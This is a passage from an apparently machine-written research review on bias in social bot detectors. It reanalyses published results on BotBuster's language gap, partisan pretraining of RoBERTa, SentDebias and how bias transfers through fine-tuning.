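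One of the nine rows behind these averages contains a mistake. For the dataset cresci-rtbust-2019, the main text lists 9.5% of users in the English group and 59.0% in the other, which leaves almost a third of users unaccounted for. The 59.0% and the accuracy next to it, 92.9%, are identical to the figures for cresci-stock-2018 in the row below, so someone probably copied them by accident. The appendix instead gives a share of 90.5%, which brings the total to 100%, and an accuracy of 94.9%. With the appendix's figures, average accuracy outside English is 97.2% and the gap shrinks from 1.8 points to 1.5. Leaving the dataset out gives a gap of about 1.25 points.

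The table below uses the corrected row. The numbers of bots and humans come from Ng and Carley's description of the same datasets.

| Dataset | Bots | Humans | Accuracy, English group | Accuracy, other users | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| astroturf | 585 | 0 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 0.2 |
| botometer-feedback-2019 | 143 | 386 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 0.6 |
| botwiki-2019 | 704 | 0 | 97.2% | 95.9% | 1.3 |
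| cresci-rtbust-2019 | 391 | 368 | 98.8% | 94.9% | 3.9 |
| cresci-stock-2018 | 18,508 | 7,479 | 98.8% | 92.9% | 5.9 |
| gilani-2017 | 1,130 | 1,522 | 97.9% | 97.4% | 0.5 |
| midterm-2018 | 42,446 | 8,092 | 99.6% | 98.6% | 1.0 |
| varol | 826 | 1,747 | 98.2% | 97.7% | 0.5 |
| verified-2019 | 0 | 2,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.0 |

BotBuster was more accurate for the English group in eight datasets and equally accurate for both groups in the ninth. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction, because it depends heavily on the two Cresci datasets. Without them, the gap would be about 0.6 points.

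The averages also give every dataset the same weight. Weighting them by the user counts in the appendix would widen the gap to about 2.6 points, but those counts are suspect. For verified-2019, the appendix lists 27,737 users, while Ng and Carley had 2,000. For cresci-rtbust-2019, it lists 3,580, while Ng and Carley had 759 and *Detection of Novel Social Bots* lists 693. Perhaps some of the figures are counts of tweets rather than people.

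For users, the more important problem is that accuracy does not show how many humans BotBuster called bots. In cresci-stock-2018, about 29% of the accounts were human by Ng and Carley's count. If the same share held among users outside the English group, the 7.1% error rate could mean that BotBuster flagged no humans and missed 10% of the bots, or equally that it found every bot and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the humans. Ng and colleagues recommend that researchers compare false positives and false negatives between groups, but they report neither for their own test.

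Three of the datasets contain only one kind of account, so they show which kind of error BotBuster made. The astroturf and botwiki datasets contain only bots, so their gaps of 0.2 and 1.3 points are equal opportunity gaps, meaning that BotBuster missed slightly more bots outside English. The only all-human dataset, verified-2019, has a false-positive rate of 0.1% in both groups. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because BotBuster's rule for verified accounts should classify them regardless of language. (Oddly, Ng and Carley report that their fixed rules applied to only 1.3% of this dataset.) These three datasets provide no evidence that BotBuster flags more humans who write in other languages, but the six mixed datasets don't rule it out.

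### Accounts that BotBuster may have seen before

All nine datasets were among the ten Twitter collections that Ng and Carley used to train BotBuster in 2023. *FATe of Bots* does not report excluding the training accounts from its test, and the scores suggest that they were included. The best version of BotBuster had F1 scores of 45.5% on the varol dataset and 48.8% on gilani-2017 when Ng and Carley tested it on accounts held back from training. In *FATe of Bots*, its accuracy on both datasets is about 98%. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but they should not differ this much on datasets with this many bots and humans. The 2025 update may have improved BotBuster, but a simpler explanation is that it was tested on accounts it had been trained on.

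A detector makes few mistakes on accounts it was trained on, whatever their language, so the test may hide most of the gap that new users would face. New accounts seem to be harder. On TwiBot-20, which BotBuster had not trained on, its F1 score was 60.9%, compared with 85.5% for the detector built by TwiBot-20's makers. Ng and Carley suggest that the other detector's use of network information may explain the difference. Neither paper gives BotBuster's TwiBot-20 errors by language.

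The way the test groups users may also obscure the gap, because someone who writes 75% of their tweets in English belongs to the "other" group. Ng and colleagues add that many of the non-English posts were in widely used European languages, so users who write in languages such as Amharic or Khmer could fare worse than the average.

### What could cause the gap

Ng and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy outside English to the scarcity of other languages in training data. This explanation agrees with the survey but only partly with their own figures. They describe BotBuster's training tweets as mainly English, but report that only about 40% of users in these datasets write mainly in English, so an overall shortage of users writing in other languages cannot fully explain the lower accuracy. The remaining 60% write in many languages, however, so each language may still have few training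 accounts.

BotBuster's text features are another possible cause. The 2023 version calculated a reading-difficulty score from word and sentence length, using a formula that the US military adopted for English manuals. It also rated the emotional tone of words with a dictionary built from surveys of students at two American universities and residents of Durham, North Carolina. Such measures probably work poorly on Turkish or Japanese. As with BotPercent's hand-made features, that would be a design flaw, whereas a weakness in BERT's handling of other languages would be inherited.

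Researchers could use the multilingual update to test this by training the 2023 and 2025 versions on the same accounts and running both on the same new ones. If the gap narrowed, the handling of text was probably part of the cause.

Ng and colleagues also write that people in parts of Southeast Asia and Africa often use social media collectively or to earn money, and that a classifier trained on Western accounts may misclassify this behavior as automated. A better text encoder would not help these users, because the difference is in how they behave.

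### Users who report that a platform mistook them for bots

To illustrate what a false flag can mean, Ng and colleagues searched the Reddit forums for Instagram, Facebook and Twitter for the phrase "I'm a bot" in May 2024. They read the top 20 threads from each forum and counted 41 of the 60 as relevant, though one Facebook thread appears twice in their list.

Many of the writers had lost access to their accounts or had trouble logging in. Others could no longer comment, follow people or send messages. One user could not share nature photographs, and another felt left out because all their friends talked on the platform. Facebook asked one person for a phone number and a photo. Appeals came up in nine threads, and no user reported success. Five users found no way to appeal, and four got no answer, including one who had waited seven months.

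These stories show that false flags can do lasting harm, but they cannot be used to estimate how often platforms wrongly flag accounts or how often appeals fail. People who got their accounts back quickly had little reason to post, and nobody could verify that every writer was innocent. The search phrase was in English and the study does not record the users' countries or first languages, so the threads cannot show whether some groups suffer more. The detectors the platforms used are also unknown.

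### Detectors of machine-written text

An account classifier that treats machine-written text as a sign of a bot could inherit a bias against people who are still learning English. Developers may be drawn to this signal because language models can now write a bot's posts.

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students, of whom 10,664 were English learners. All the essays were human-written, so every flag was a false positive. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much gender, ethnicity, learner status and economic status contributed to the errors, controlling for the length and predictability of each text. Most detectors scored English learners' essays as more likely to be machine-written. In four of them, the effect was statistically significant and met the researchers'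 threshold for size, which was that learner status account for at least 5% of the model's explanatory power.

These four were mostly poor detectors. In a separate test on essays written by humans and machines, two of them did worse than guessing. Desklib, the most accurate of the 16, gave learners and other students almost the same average score. Across all 16, better detectors tended to show less bias, so a bot researcher who chose a good one might avoid much of the bias.

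Ethnicity appeared to matter among the learners. Seven detectors flagged essays by at least one group of non-White learners significantly more often than the rest, and only one did so for White learners. But the sample had 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, and a difference of the same size is harder to detect in the smaller group. The essays are much longer than tweets and all come from American schools, so the figures do not apply to social media.

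Recent bot detectors do not seem to use such tools, and none of the descriptions in the FATe survey mentions one. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* chose three detectors to represent the field in 2026: a random forest that uses behaviour and profile data, BotBuster, and a language model that classifies accounts from examples in its prompt. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* uses an account's history instead, and tests whether its detector still works when bots' tweets lose their telltale surface features. It also notes that there is no public, manually labelled dataset of confirmed language-model bots, which makes a machine-text signal hard to validate.

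BotBuster's reading-difficulty score comes closest to such a signal. Ng and Carley included linguistic features because earlier research had found that bots write more simply than humans. People who write in a second language may also use short words and sentences, so BotBuster could misclassify them as bots even when all their tweets are in English. *FATe of Bots* would miss this effect because it would place these users in the English group.

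## RoBERTa after further training on partisan news and forums

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of pretraining text by further training copies of RoBERTa, the encoder in BotRGCN and LMBot, on different political material. The HOFA paper cites this experiment in its warning about inherited bias. The models classified single messages rather than accounts and used no graph, so the results are relevant only to how a graph-based detector processes text.

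### How the copies differed

Feng and colleagues gathered six text collections of similar size, three of news and three of Reddit posts, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each source. They sorted the news using ratings from AllSides, a website that classifies outlets by political leaning. For Reddit, they used earlier researchers' lists of left- and right-leaning forums and treated non-political forums as the centre. They also removed Reddit posts that a hate-speech classifier flagged, so any effect should come from ordinary political text.

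The researchers continued pretraining each copy of RoBERTa on one collection. They then fine-tuned the original and the four partisan copies on the same labelled data with the same settings. One task was to detect hate speech in Hate-Identity, a dataset of 159,872 texts, 30% of them hateful, sorted by the group they target. Another was to detect misinformation among 29,556 items from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Because fine-tuning changed the encoder's weights, the results apply more directly to LMBot than to a detector with a frozen encoder.

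The copies differed only in their added text, but that text varied in more than politics. For example, the right-leaning Reddit collection had about a sixth more posts than the left-leaning one, and its posts were longer. The researchers also did not test the centrist copies on either task, so a difference between a partisan copy and the original RoBERTa could come from extra training of any kind. Comparisons between left and right copies avoid this problem.

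### What the political compass measures

To see whether the added text had changed RoBERTa's political leaning, the researchers used the political compass test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". Respondents choose one of four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The test converts the weighted answers into an economic score, from −10 (left) to 10 (right), and a social score, from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

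RoBERTa fills gaps in text, so the researchers gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and took its ten most probable words for the gap. They added up the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "support" and, separately, of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". The larger total determined whether the answer counted as agreement or disagreement, and the answer counted as strong if the totals differed by more than 0.3.

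Left-leaning Reddit text caused the largest shift, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved the social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the test's unpublished scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. They found that 43 statements affect the social score, 18 affect the economic score, and one affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on a social statement moves the score by 0.47 points on average, so a 6-point shift equals about 13 such switches.

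That is a large change, but it may not be entirely political. Debevc and colleagues also found that giving the same answer to every statement can put a respondent more than 4 points from the centre of the social axis. If the added text made RoBERTa more likely to write "agree" whatever the statement, its score could move several points. The smaller shifts are even harder to interpret, because changing the questionnaire's language in tests of eight newer models often moved the scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, about as much as partisan news moved RoBERTa's social score.

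Feng and colleagues repeated the test with other prompts and with paraphrased statements, and found the models' leanings "moderately stable". They acknowledge that the test centres on Western debates and that critics consider its statements vague. These weaknesses do not affect the comparison of classifiers, which depends on the added training text rather than on the compass scores.

### Hate speech by targeted group

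Further training on partisan text barely changed overall performance on Hate-Identity. Balanced accuracy was 88.74% for the original RoBERTa and ranged from 88.34% for the Reddit-right copy to 88.78% for the Reddit-left copy. The reported spread between runs was 0.2 to 0.4 points. Only the Reddit-right copy differed significantly from the original.

The results by targeted group varied more. The table gives the percentage of texts that each copy classified correctly.

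| Targeted group | News-left | Reddit-left | News-right | Reddit-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 89.90 | 88.68 | 89.26 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Jews | 89.85 | 89.50 | 89.74 | 89.00 |
| Asian people | 91.55 | 90.66 | 90.62 | 89.72 |
| Latinx people | 91.28 | 91.15 | 89.97 | 89.31 |
| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 |
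| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning models are better at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. Their results support the first claim more than the second. Both left copies were more accurate than both right copies for six groups (Black, Muslim, LGBTQ+, Asian and Latinx people, and women). Both right copies were more accurate than both left copies only for white people, and the Reddit-right copy had the lowest accuracy of all on men.

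The individual gaps are close to what chance could produce. Accuracy varied among the copies by 1.9 points for Black people and 1.7 points for white people. The published percentages imply about 3,415 test texts for the first group and 1,560 for the second. If the copies' errors were independent, the 95% margins of error for these gaps would be about 1.5 and 2.4 points. Only the gap for Black people exceeds its margin, and it is the largest of several possible comparisons.

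Variation between training runs adds uncertainty. The percentages for white people match whole numbers of correctly classified texts, so they probably come from a single run of each copy. The researchers report the spread between runs only for the whole test set, and it is probably larger for a single group. The agreement across six groups is better evidence than any one gap, though it depends on the same four copies.

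Accuracy also doesn't show which errors changed. The paper reports precision (the share of flagged texts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful texts the classifier finds). Together with accuracy, these figures give the approximate false-positive rates below.

| Copy | Hateful texts found, Black people | Hateful texts found, white people | Harmless texts flagged, Black people | Harmless texts flagged, white people |
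|---|---|---|---|---|
| News-left | 84.7% | 72.2% | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| Reddit-left | 87.0% | 75.9% | 8.9% | 10.8% |
| News-right | 85.3% | 72.6% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| Reddit-right | 87.4% | 73.0% | 11.7% | 7.0% |

The Reddit-right copy found as much hate speech against Black people as the Reddit-left copy did. Its accuracy was lower because it flagged more of the harmless texts that the dataset lists under Black people. It wrongly flagged more texts than the Reddit-left copy in nine of the ten groups but fewer in the group for white people, so a general tendency to flag more does not alone explain the difference.

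Between these two copies, the false-positive gap went from 1.9 points against the white group to 4.7 points against the Black group. This 6.6-point swing is about twice what chance in the choice of test texts would explain, although a second training run might give a different figure. The accuracy gap between the two groups narrowed from 4.7 points to 1.2, so the Reddit-right copy would seem fairer if judged only on accuracy.

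These groups are the people a text targets, whereas fairness in bot detection concerns the people who write the posts. A classifier that wrongly flags harmless texts about Black people would hurt Black users most if they write more of those texts than other users do, but the experiment did not record who wrote the texts.

### Misinformation by news source

The misinformation results are closer to account classification in one respect, because they compare publishers. Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media than from left-leaning media, and that right-leaning models show the opposite pattern. The table shows accuracy in percent and the smallest number of test items consistent with the percentages in each row.

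| Source and leaning | Items | News-left | Reddit-left | News-right | Reddit-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffington Post (left) | 142 | 89.44 | 88.73 | 89.44 | 90.85 |
| New York Times (left) | 158 | 86.08 | 83.54 | 86.71 | 86.71 |
| CNN (left) | 185 | 87.57 | 84.86 | 89.19 | 90.81 |
| NPR (left) | 77 | 89.61 | 92.21 | 90.91 | 84.42 |
| Guardian (left) | 45 | 82.22 | 84.44 | 86.67 | 84.44 |
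| Fox (right) | 87 | 93.10 | 89.66 | 88.51 | 91.95 |
| Washington Examiner (right) | 28 | 92.86 | 96.43 | 85.71 | 96.43 |
| Breitbart (right) | 46 | 91.30 | 80.43 | 89.13 | 84.78 |
| Washington Times (right) | 34 | 82.35 | 91.18 | 82.35 | 85.29 |
| National Review (right) | 27 | 96.30 | 96.30 | 92.59 | 96.30 |

CNN fits the researchers' description well, but NPR does not. The Reddit-left copy was the most accurate on NPR and the Reddit-right copy was the least accurate. Many of the differences come from very few items. For National Review, the difference between 96.30% and 92.59% appears to be one item.

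Pooling the sources gives a steadier comparison. On the five left-leaning sources, the right copies averaged 88.6% and the left copies 86.9%. On the five right-leaning sources, the left copies averaged 90.5% and the right copies 89.2%. Both differences are in the direction the researchers describe, but smaller than their rough margins of error of about 2.6 and 4 points.

The added text had a clearer effect on overall accuracy. On the full misinformation test, balanced accuracy was 88.80% for the original RoBERTa, 88.61% for the news-left copy and 86.01% for the Reddit-right copy. The spread between runs was at most 0.5 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that partisan pretraining can weaken a misinformation detector than that it biases the detector in favour of one side's media.

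### Combining the partisan copies

Feng and colleagues propose an ensemble as a remedy, which combines the outputs of several models. They hoped that the errors of copies with different leanings would offset one another. On Hate-Identity, the ensemble reached a balanced accuracy of 90.21%, compared with 88.78% for the best partisan copy. The corresponding figures were 91.84% and 90.19% on a second hate-speech set, and 90.88% and 88.61% on misinformation. The ensemble also beat the original RoBERTa on all three.

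Political variety may not be why the partisan ensemble outperforms its members. Ensembles often do so simply because separately trained models make different mistakes. A fair test would compare the partisan ensemble with an equally large ensemble of copies all trained on the same text. The partisan ensemble also takes more computing power, and the researchers note that people might have to resolve disagreements between its members.

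The ensemble was scored only on whole test sets, so there is no evidence that it narrows gaps between groups. None of the individual copies was consistently fairer than the others. The news-right copy had the smallest difference in accuracy between its best and worst groups, at 4.3 points compared with about 6 for the others. The Reddit-left copy had the smallest difference in the share of hateful texts found, at 13.5 points compared with 15.6 to 17.9 for the others. Differences this large in all four copies probably come mainly from something they share, such as the original RoBERTa, the labelled data or the difficulty of the texts.

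### Follow-up studies in 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the partisan training. The closest follow-ups prompt a model to take on a political role without changing its weights. In *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025) had one model judge memes in the roles of 60 fictional people from the four quadrants of the political compass. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.863 between roles in the same quadrant and 0.851 between roles in different quadrants, so politics made almost no difference.

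A larger study, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), found a pattern more like that of the partisan copies. It tested six models on material that included 10,000 texts from Hate-Identity. The roles had little effect on overall accuracy, but models in left-leaning and right-leaning roles differed in how readily they labelled content harmful. In a separate task about political targets, the models tended to defend the side whose role they had been given.

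Debevc and colleagues tested political roles on 13,320 Hate-Identity texts, divided equally among the ten groups. The roles changed the predicted probability of hate speech by a standard deviation of at most 0.13, an effect the researchers call modest. But this figure pools all ten groups, so it could hide a role that raises the probability for one group and lowers it for another.

Further training changes the model itself, so weak effects from prompts do not refute the 2023 result. An experiment by Steed and colleagues (2022) is a more relevant challenge. They altered language models before fine-tuning and found little transfer of bias. The partisan training may also be hard to repeat exactly, since Feng and colleagues planned to restrict access to their text collections to prevent misuse.

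## Fine-tuned classifiers after stereotypes were removed from the language model

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether removing stereotypes from RoBERTa before fine-tuning makes the resulting classifier fairer, as it should if the classifier inherits them from the language model. They found little improvement. They changed the model's weights directly, whereas the partisan experiment added text.

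They call the idea under test the bias transfer hypothesis. In its strong form, stereotypes in a pretrained model persist through fine-tuning and cause harm in the finished classifier, so altering the stereotypes should alter the classifier's errors. In the weaker form, the pretrained model at least mostly determines the harm. The HOFA paper's warning of inherited bias would hold even if the language model contributed only a small part of a group difference.

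### Biographies and toxic comments

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks. The first was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography. The researchers grouped the dataset's more than 400,000 biographies by pronoun because it lacked the subjects' own account of their gender. They used a version without the pronouns, so the classifier could pick up gender only from other clues, such as the word "mother". For each occupation, they divided the share of she/her biographies that the classifier got right by the share for he/him biographies. This is the equal opportunity gap written as a ratio, and 1 means equal treatment.

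The second task was to identify which of nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic. The researchers chose 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", and compared the false-positive rate for comments containing each term with the overall rate.

Classifying the biographies is closer to account classification than classifying the comments is. The biographies resemble the profile descriptions that detectors such as HOFA encode, and a mistake affects the person described. A wrongly flagged comment affects its writer, but the experiment did not consider the writer's group.

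Before fine-tuning, Steed and colleagues measured RoBERTa's stereotypes. For occupations, they compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences such as "___ is a nurse". For identity terms, they let RoBERTa complete sentences about people with that identity and scored how negative the completions were. They then altered the model by giving it random weights (equivalent to skipping pretraining), adding random noise to its word embeddings, or applying a debiasing method called SentDebias. After each change, they fine-tuned the model and measured the classifier's group differences.

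### How SentDebias subtracts a bias direction

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, designed SentDebias on the assumption that gender corresponds to the same direction in an embedding whatever the sentence is about. They start with word pairs such as "he" and "she", find real sentences that contain one of the words, and make a copy of each with the other word. The sentences come from Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit, the TV series *Friends* and spoken reviews. A language model then encodes both versions, and a statistical method called principal component analysis finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. According to *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for such methods, one direction is usually enough. The last step removes it from every embedding:

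$$\hat h = h - \gamma\,\langle h, v\rangle\, v$$

Here $h$ is the original embedding, $\hat h$ is the debiased one, and $v$ is the bias direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product $\langle h, v\rangle$, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in $h$ and $v$, measures how far $h$ extends along $v$. Steed and colleagues added the multiplier $\gamma$ to vary the strength of the debiasing. The standard method uses $\gamma = 1$.

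Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8). "He is a surgeon" has the embedding (2, 1), and "She is a surgeon" has (0.2, −1.4). The first has a component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along the gender direction, so SentDebias subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The second has a component of 0.2 × 0.6 − 1.4 × 0.8 = −1, so SentDebias adds (0.6, 0.8), which also leaves (0.8, −0.6). A classifier can no longer tell the two sentences apart. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, half of the difference would remain. Values above 1 subtract too much. At 50, the highest setting in the experiment, the first sentence's component along the gender direction would change from 2 to −98.

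The method removes only the information along the chosen direction. If the model also encodes gender indirectly in another direction, a classifier can still use it.

Liang and colleagues tested SentDebias on BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa. One test measured whether BERT associated male names with careers and female names with family, with 0 meaning no association. SentDebias moved the score from 0.48 to −0.10. But when the researchers fine-tuned BERT to judge film reviews, the score was 0.04 before they applied SentDebias, so fine-tuning alone had removed most of the association, at least on that test.

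### Gaps that remained after the changes

SentDebias reduced RoBERTa's pronoun stereotypes, but the classifier's gaps between pronoun groups stayed roughly the same. Surgeons with he/him pronouns were still 1.3 times as likely as surgeons with she/her pronouns to have their biographies classified correctly. For example, if the classifier were correct for 65% of the he/him surgeons, it would be correct for 50% of the she/her surgeons.

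The table compares each altered model with the unaltered RoBERTa. A correlation of 1 means the two models had the same pattern of bias across occupations or identity terms, and 0 means their patterns were unrelated.

| Change before fine-tuning | Stereotypes, occupations | Classifier gaps, occupations | Stereotypes, identity terms | Classifier gaps, identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
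| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias at 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | not given | not given |

The model without pretraining is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. It had no stereotypes to pass on, yet after fine-tuning its gaps followed nearly the same pattern across occupations. The biographies and their labels were evidently enough to create that pattern. SentDebias provides weaker evidence because it shrank RoBERTa's stereotypes without removing them, and they also kept most of their pattern.

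However, a correlation does not measure the size of the gaps, and it would still be 1 if every gap had halved. For the biographies, Steed and colleagues report that the spread of the gaps also changed very little. For the comments, the typical bias fell modestly when they added noise or skipped pretraining, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not. The comment classifier without pretraining is a weak basis for comparison because its accuracy was only 67.4%, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary one.

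### The fine-tuning data as an explanation

To find out what predicted the gaps in the biographies, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression across occupations and model versions:

$$\log\frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{she}}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{he}}} = a + b\,s + c\,p$$

TPR is the share of biographies that the classifier gets right, $s$ is the strength of RoBERTa's association between the occupation and "she", and $p$ is the share of she/her biographies for that occupation in the fine-tuning data. $a$ includes a constant and adjustments for the model version and the wording of the stereotype test.

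For the pretrained versions together, $c$ was 0.633. If $p$ rises by 0.1, or 10 percentage points, the logarithm rises by 0.063 and the ratio by 6.5%, so an occupation with a ratio of 0.77, about that of surgeons, would move to 0.82. The coefficient $b$ was only −0.018, so lowering the association by 0.3, about what SentDebias achieved for nurses, corresponded to a 0.5% rise in the ratio. In the unaltered RoBERTa, the pronoun associations alone explained 3% of the variation in the gaps, and adding the share of she/her biographies raised this to 50%. These estimates are probably less precise than they look, because the regression's 6,020 data points come from the same 28 occupations.

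The language model mattered more for toxic comments than for biographies, so the conclusion that pretraining has little effect fits the comments less well. Across the pretrained versions, a rise of one standard deviation in negative associations with an identity term went with a 3.7% rise in false positives. A 10-point rise in the share of the term's mentions that were toxic went with a 6.3% rise. For the unaltered RoBERTa alone, the coefficients imply nearly equal rises of 5.9% and 6.5%.

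Steed and colleagues discarded biographies with the more common pronoun until each occupation was balanced, but the gaps barely changed. The new gaps had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. The share of she/her biographies may therefore only indicate some other difference in the data, rather than cause the gaps itself. The researchers suggest that resampling doesn't change the context in which words appear. For example, if people describe female and male surgeons differently, a balanced dataset still contains those descriptions.

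They also removed comments that mentioned the identity terms. When they removed all such comments, the correlation with the old pattern of bias was only 0.09 without pretraining, but 0.93 with it. This is the study's clearest evidence of inherited bias. The fine-tuning data no longer contained the terms, so the classifier must have learned most of its associations with them during pretraining. Pretraining may therefore matter most for groups missing from the labelled data. In TwiBot-20, for example, a text encoder's associations with a rarely represented country could survive fine-tuning because few labelled accounts provide evidence against them.

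But this experiment applies least directly to missing groups. Steed and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to biases against speakers of African American English or of languages other than English. If an encoder handles Turkish badly, neither SentDebias nor fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled accounts is likely to give it the ability it lacks.

### Debiasing that partly survived

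Jin, Barbieri and colleagues had more success with a different kind of debiasing in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one labelled dataset with a penalty for bias, replaced the final layer, and fine-tuned the model again on other data without the penalty. In the hate-speech experiments, the penalty depended on how much the prediction changed when the researchers removed an identity word such as "Muslim", so the model learned to rely less on the word.

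The table gives the results on 77,000 test sentences about various groups. The score is the sum of the gaps between each identity term's false-positive rate and the overall rate, so lower is better. Gab is a social network and Stormfront is a white-supremacist forum.

| Data for the last round | Data for the first round | One round, no penalty | Two rounds, no penalty | Two rounds, penalty in the first | One round, with penalty |
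|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, second half | Gab, first half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gab | Stormfront | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront | Gab | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Much of the penalty's effect clearly persisted when both rounds used Gab, but when the dataset changed between rounds, most of the improvement came from the extra round of fine-tuning. With Stormfront in the first round and Gab in the second, the score fell from 20.0 to 14.0 without the penalty and to 12.2 with it. That 1.8-point difference is smaller than the reported spread between runs. Penalising bias in the final task worked best in all three cases.

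The benefit also shrank when the tasks had less in common. Jin and colleagues debiased the model on occupation prediction, then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 9.3 points. It was 10.5 points after two rounds of fine-tuning without debiasing, but only 8.0 after a single round.

These results are compatible with the biography experiment. SentDebias changed RoBERTa's general associations, whereas the penalty changed how RoBERTa used certain words to assign a label similar to the one needed in the next task. For bot researchers, debiasing the encoder on one set of labelled accounts before training on another would therefore be more promising than starting with general stereotype tests.

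Newer results are more favourable to removing stereotypes before training a classifier. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) retrained versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often struggles to repay a loan. In Llama, the gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then used the models to predict income, employment and credit risk from descriptions of people, and compared men and women on three fairness measures for each of the three models and three datasets, making 27 comparisons. Of these, 24 improved with a simple classifier on top of a frozen language model, and 23 improved with fine-tuning.

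Most of the improvements were small. In the income task with frozen models, for example, the demographic parity gap fell from 30.2 to 29.9 points for Llama, and by even less for Gemma and Phi. Removing nearly nine-tenths of Llama's measured stereotype narrowed the gap by about a hundredth. The descriptions also explicitly stated each person's sex, which account data rarely do.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) draws a bolder conclusion, that ordinary fine-tuning cannot change biases from pretraining. Its evidence is that the same weight changes debiased both the basic versions of Llama and Mistral and the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. But the experiment measured stereotypes in the language models themselves, and in the biographies, changing such stereotypes had little effect on the classifier's errors. A bias may be more likely to persist when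 a model classifies from a prompt, with no fine-tuning to correct it, and no prompt-based remedy in *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reliably stopped the transfer.

### Frozen encoders

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, as LMBot does. BotRGCN probably keeps its encoder frozen, and the closest evidence on whether a bias persists in that design comes from image classifiers. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in a large image collection and pretrained a model on the collection. They then adapted the model to other tasks whose training images had no yellow squares. The adapted model often misclassified test images to which they had added the square. The effect was strong when they froze all layers but the last, and weaker when they fine-tuned the whole network.

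They use a simple linear classifier to explain why such a bias can persist. Each training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,(\hat y - y)\,x$$

where $x$ lists the features of a training example, $\hat y$ is the prediction, $y$ is the correct label and $\eta$ is the step size. If one feature is the yellow square and no training image has it, its entry in $x$ is always 0. Its weight then never changes, however long the training lasts. This may also be why RoBERTa's associations with identity terms survived when the fine-tuning comments no longer contained them.

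Salman and colleagues next spread yellow squares evenly over all classes in the new training data, so that the square no longer predicted the class. Fine-tuning the whole network on these images removed the bias. When the features were frozen, some bias remained because training could only reweight those features.

A more natural bias was harder to remove. The researchers pretrained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using pictures in which old men and young women outnumbered young men and old women four to one. They then adapted it with 10,000 other faces, balanced by age and gender. The model still tended to rate men as old and women as young, whether the researchers froze its features or fine-tuned the whole model.

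Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They fine-tuned whole image models to recognise 11 attributes, such as earrings, from 1,024 pictures each. Starting from a model pretrained to recognise gender increased the false-positive gap between women and men for only four of the 11. The disadvantage of starting from this model disappeared with about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Unlike in the biography experiment, adjusting the fine-tuning data also reduced bias. In one case, raising women's share of the pictures with an attribute from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half.

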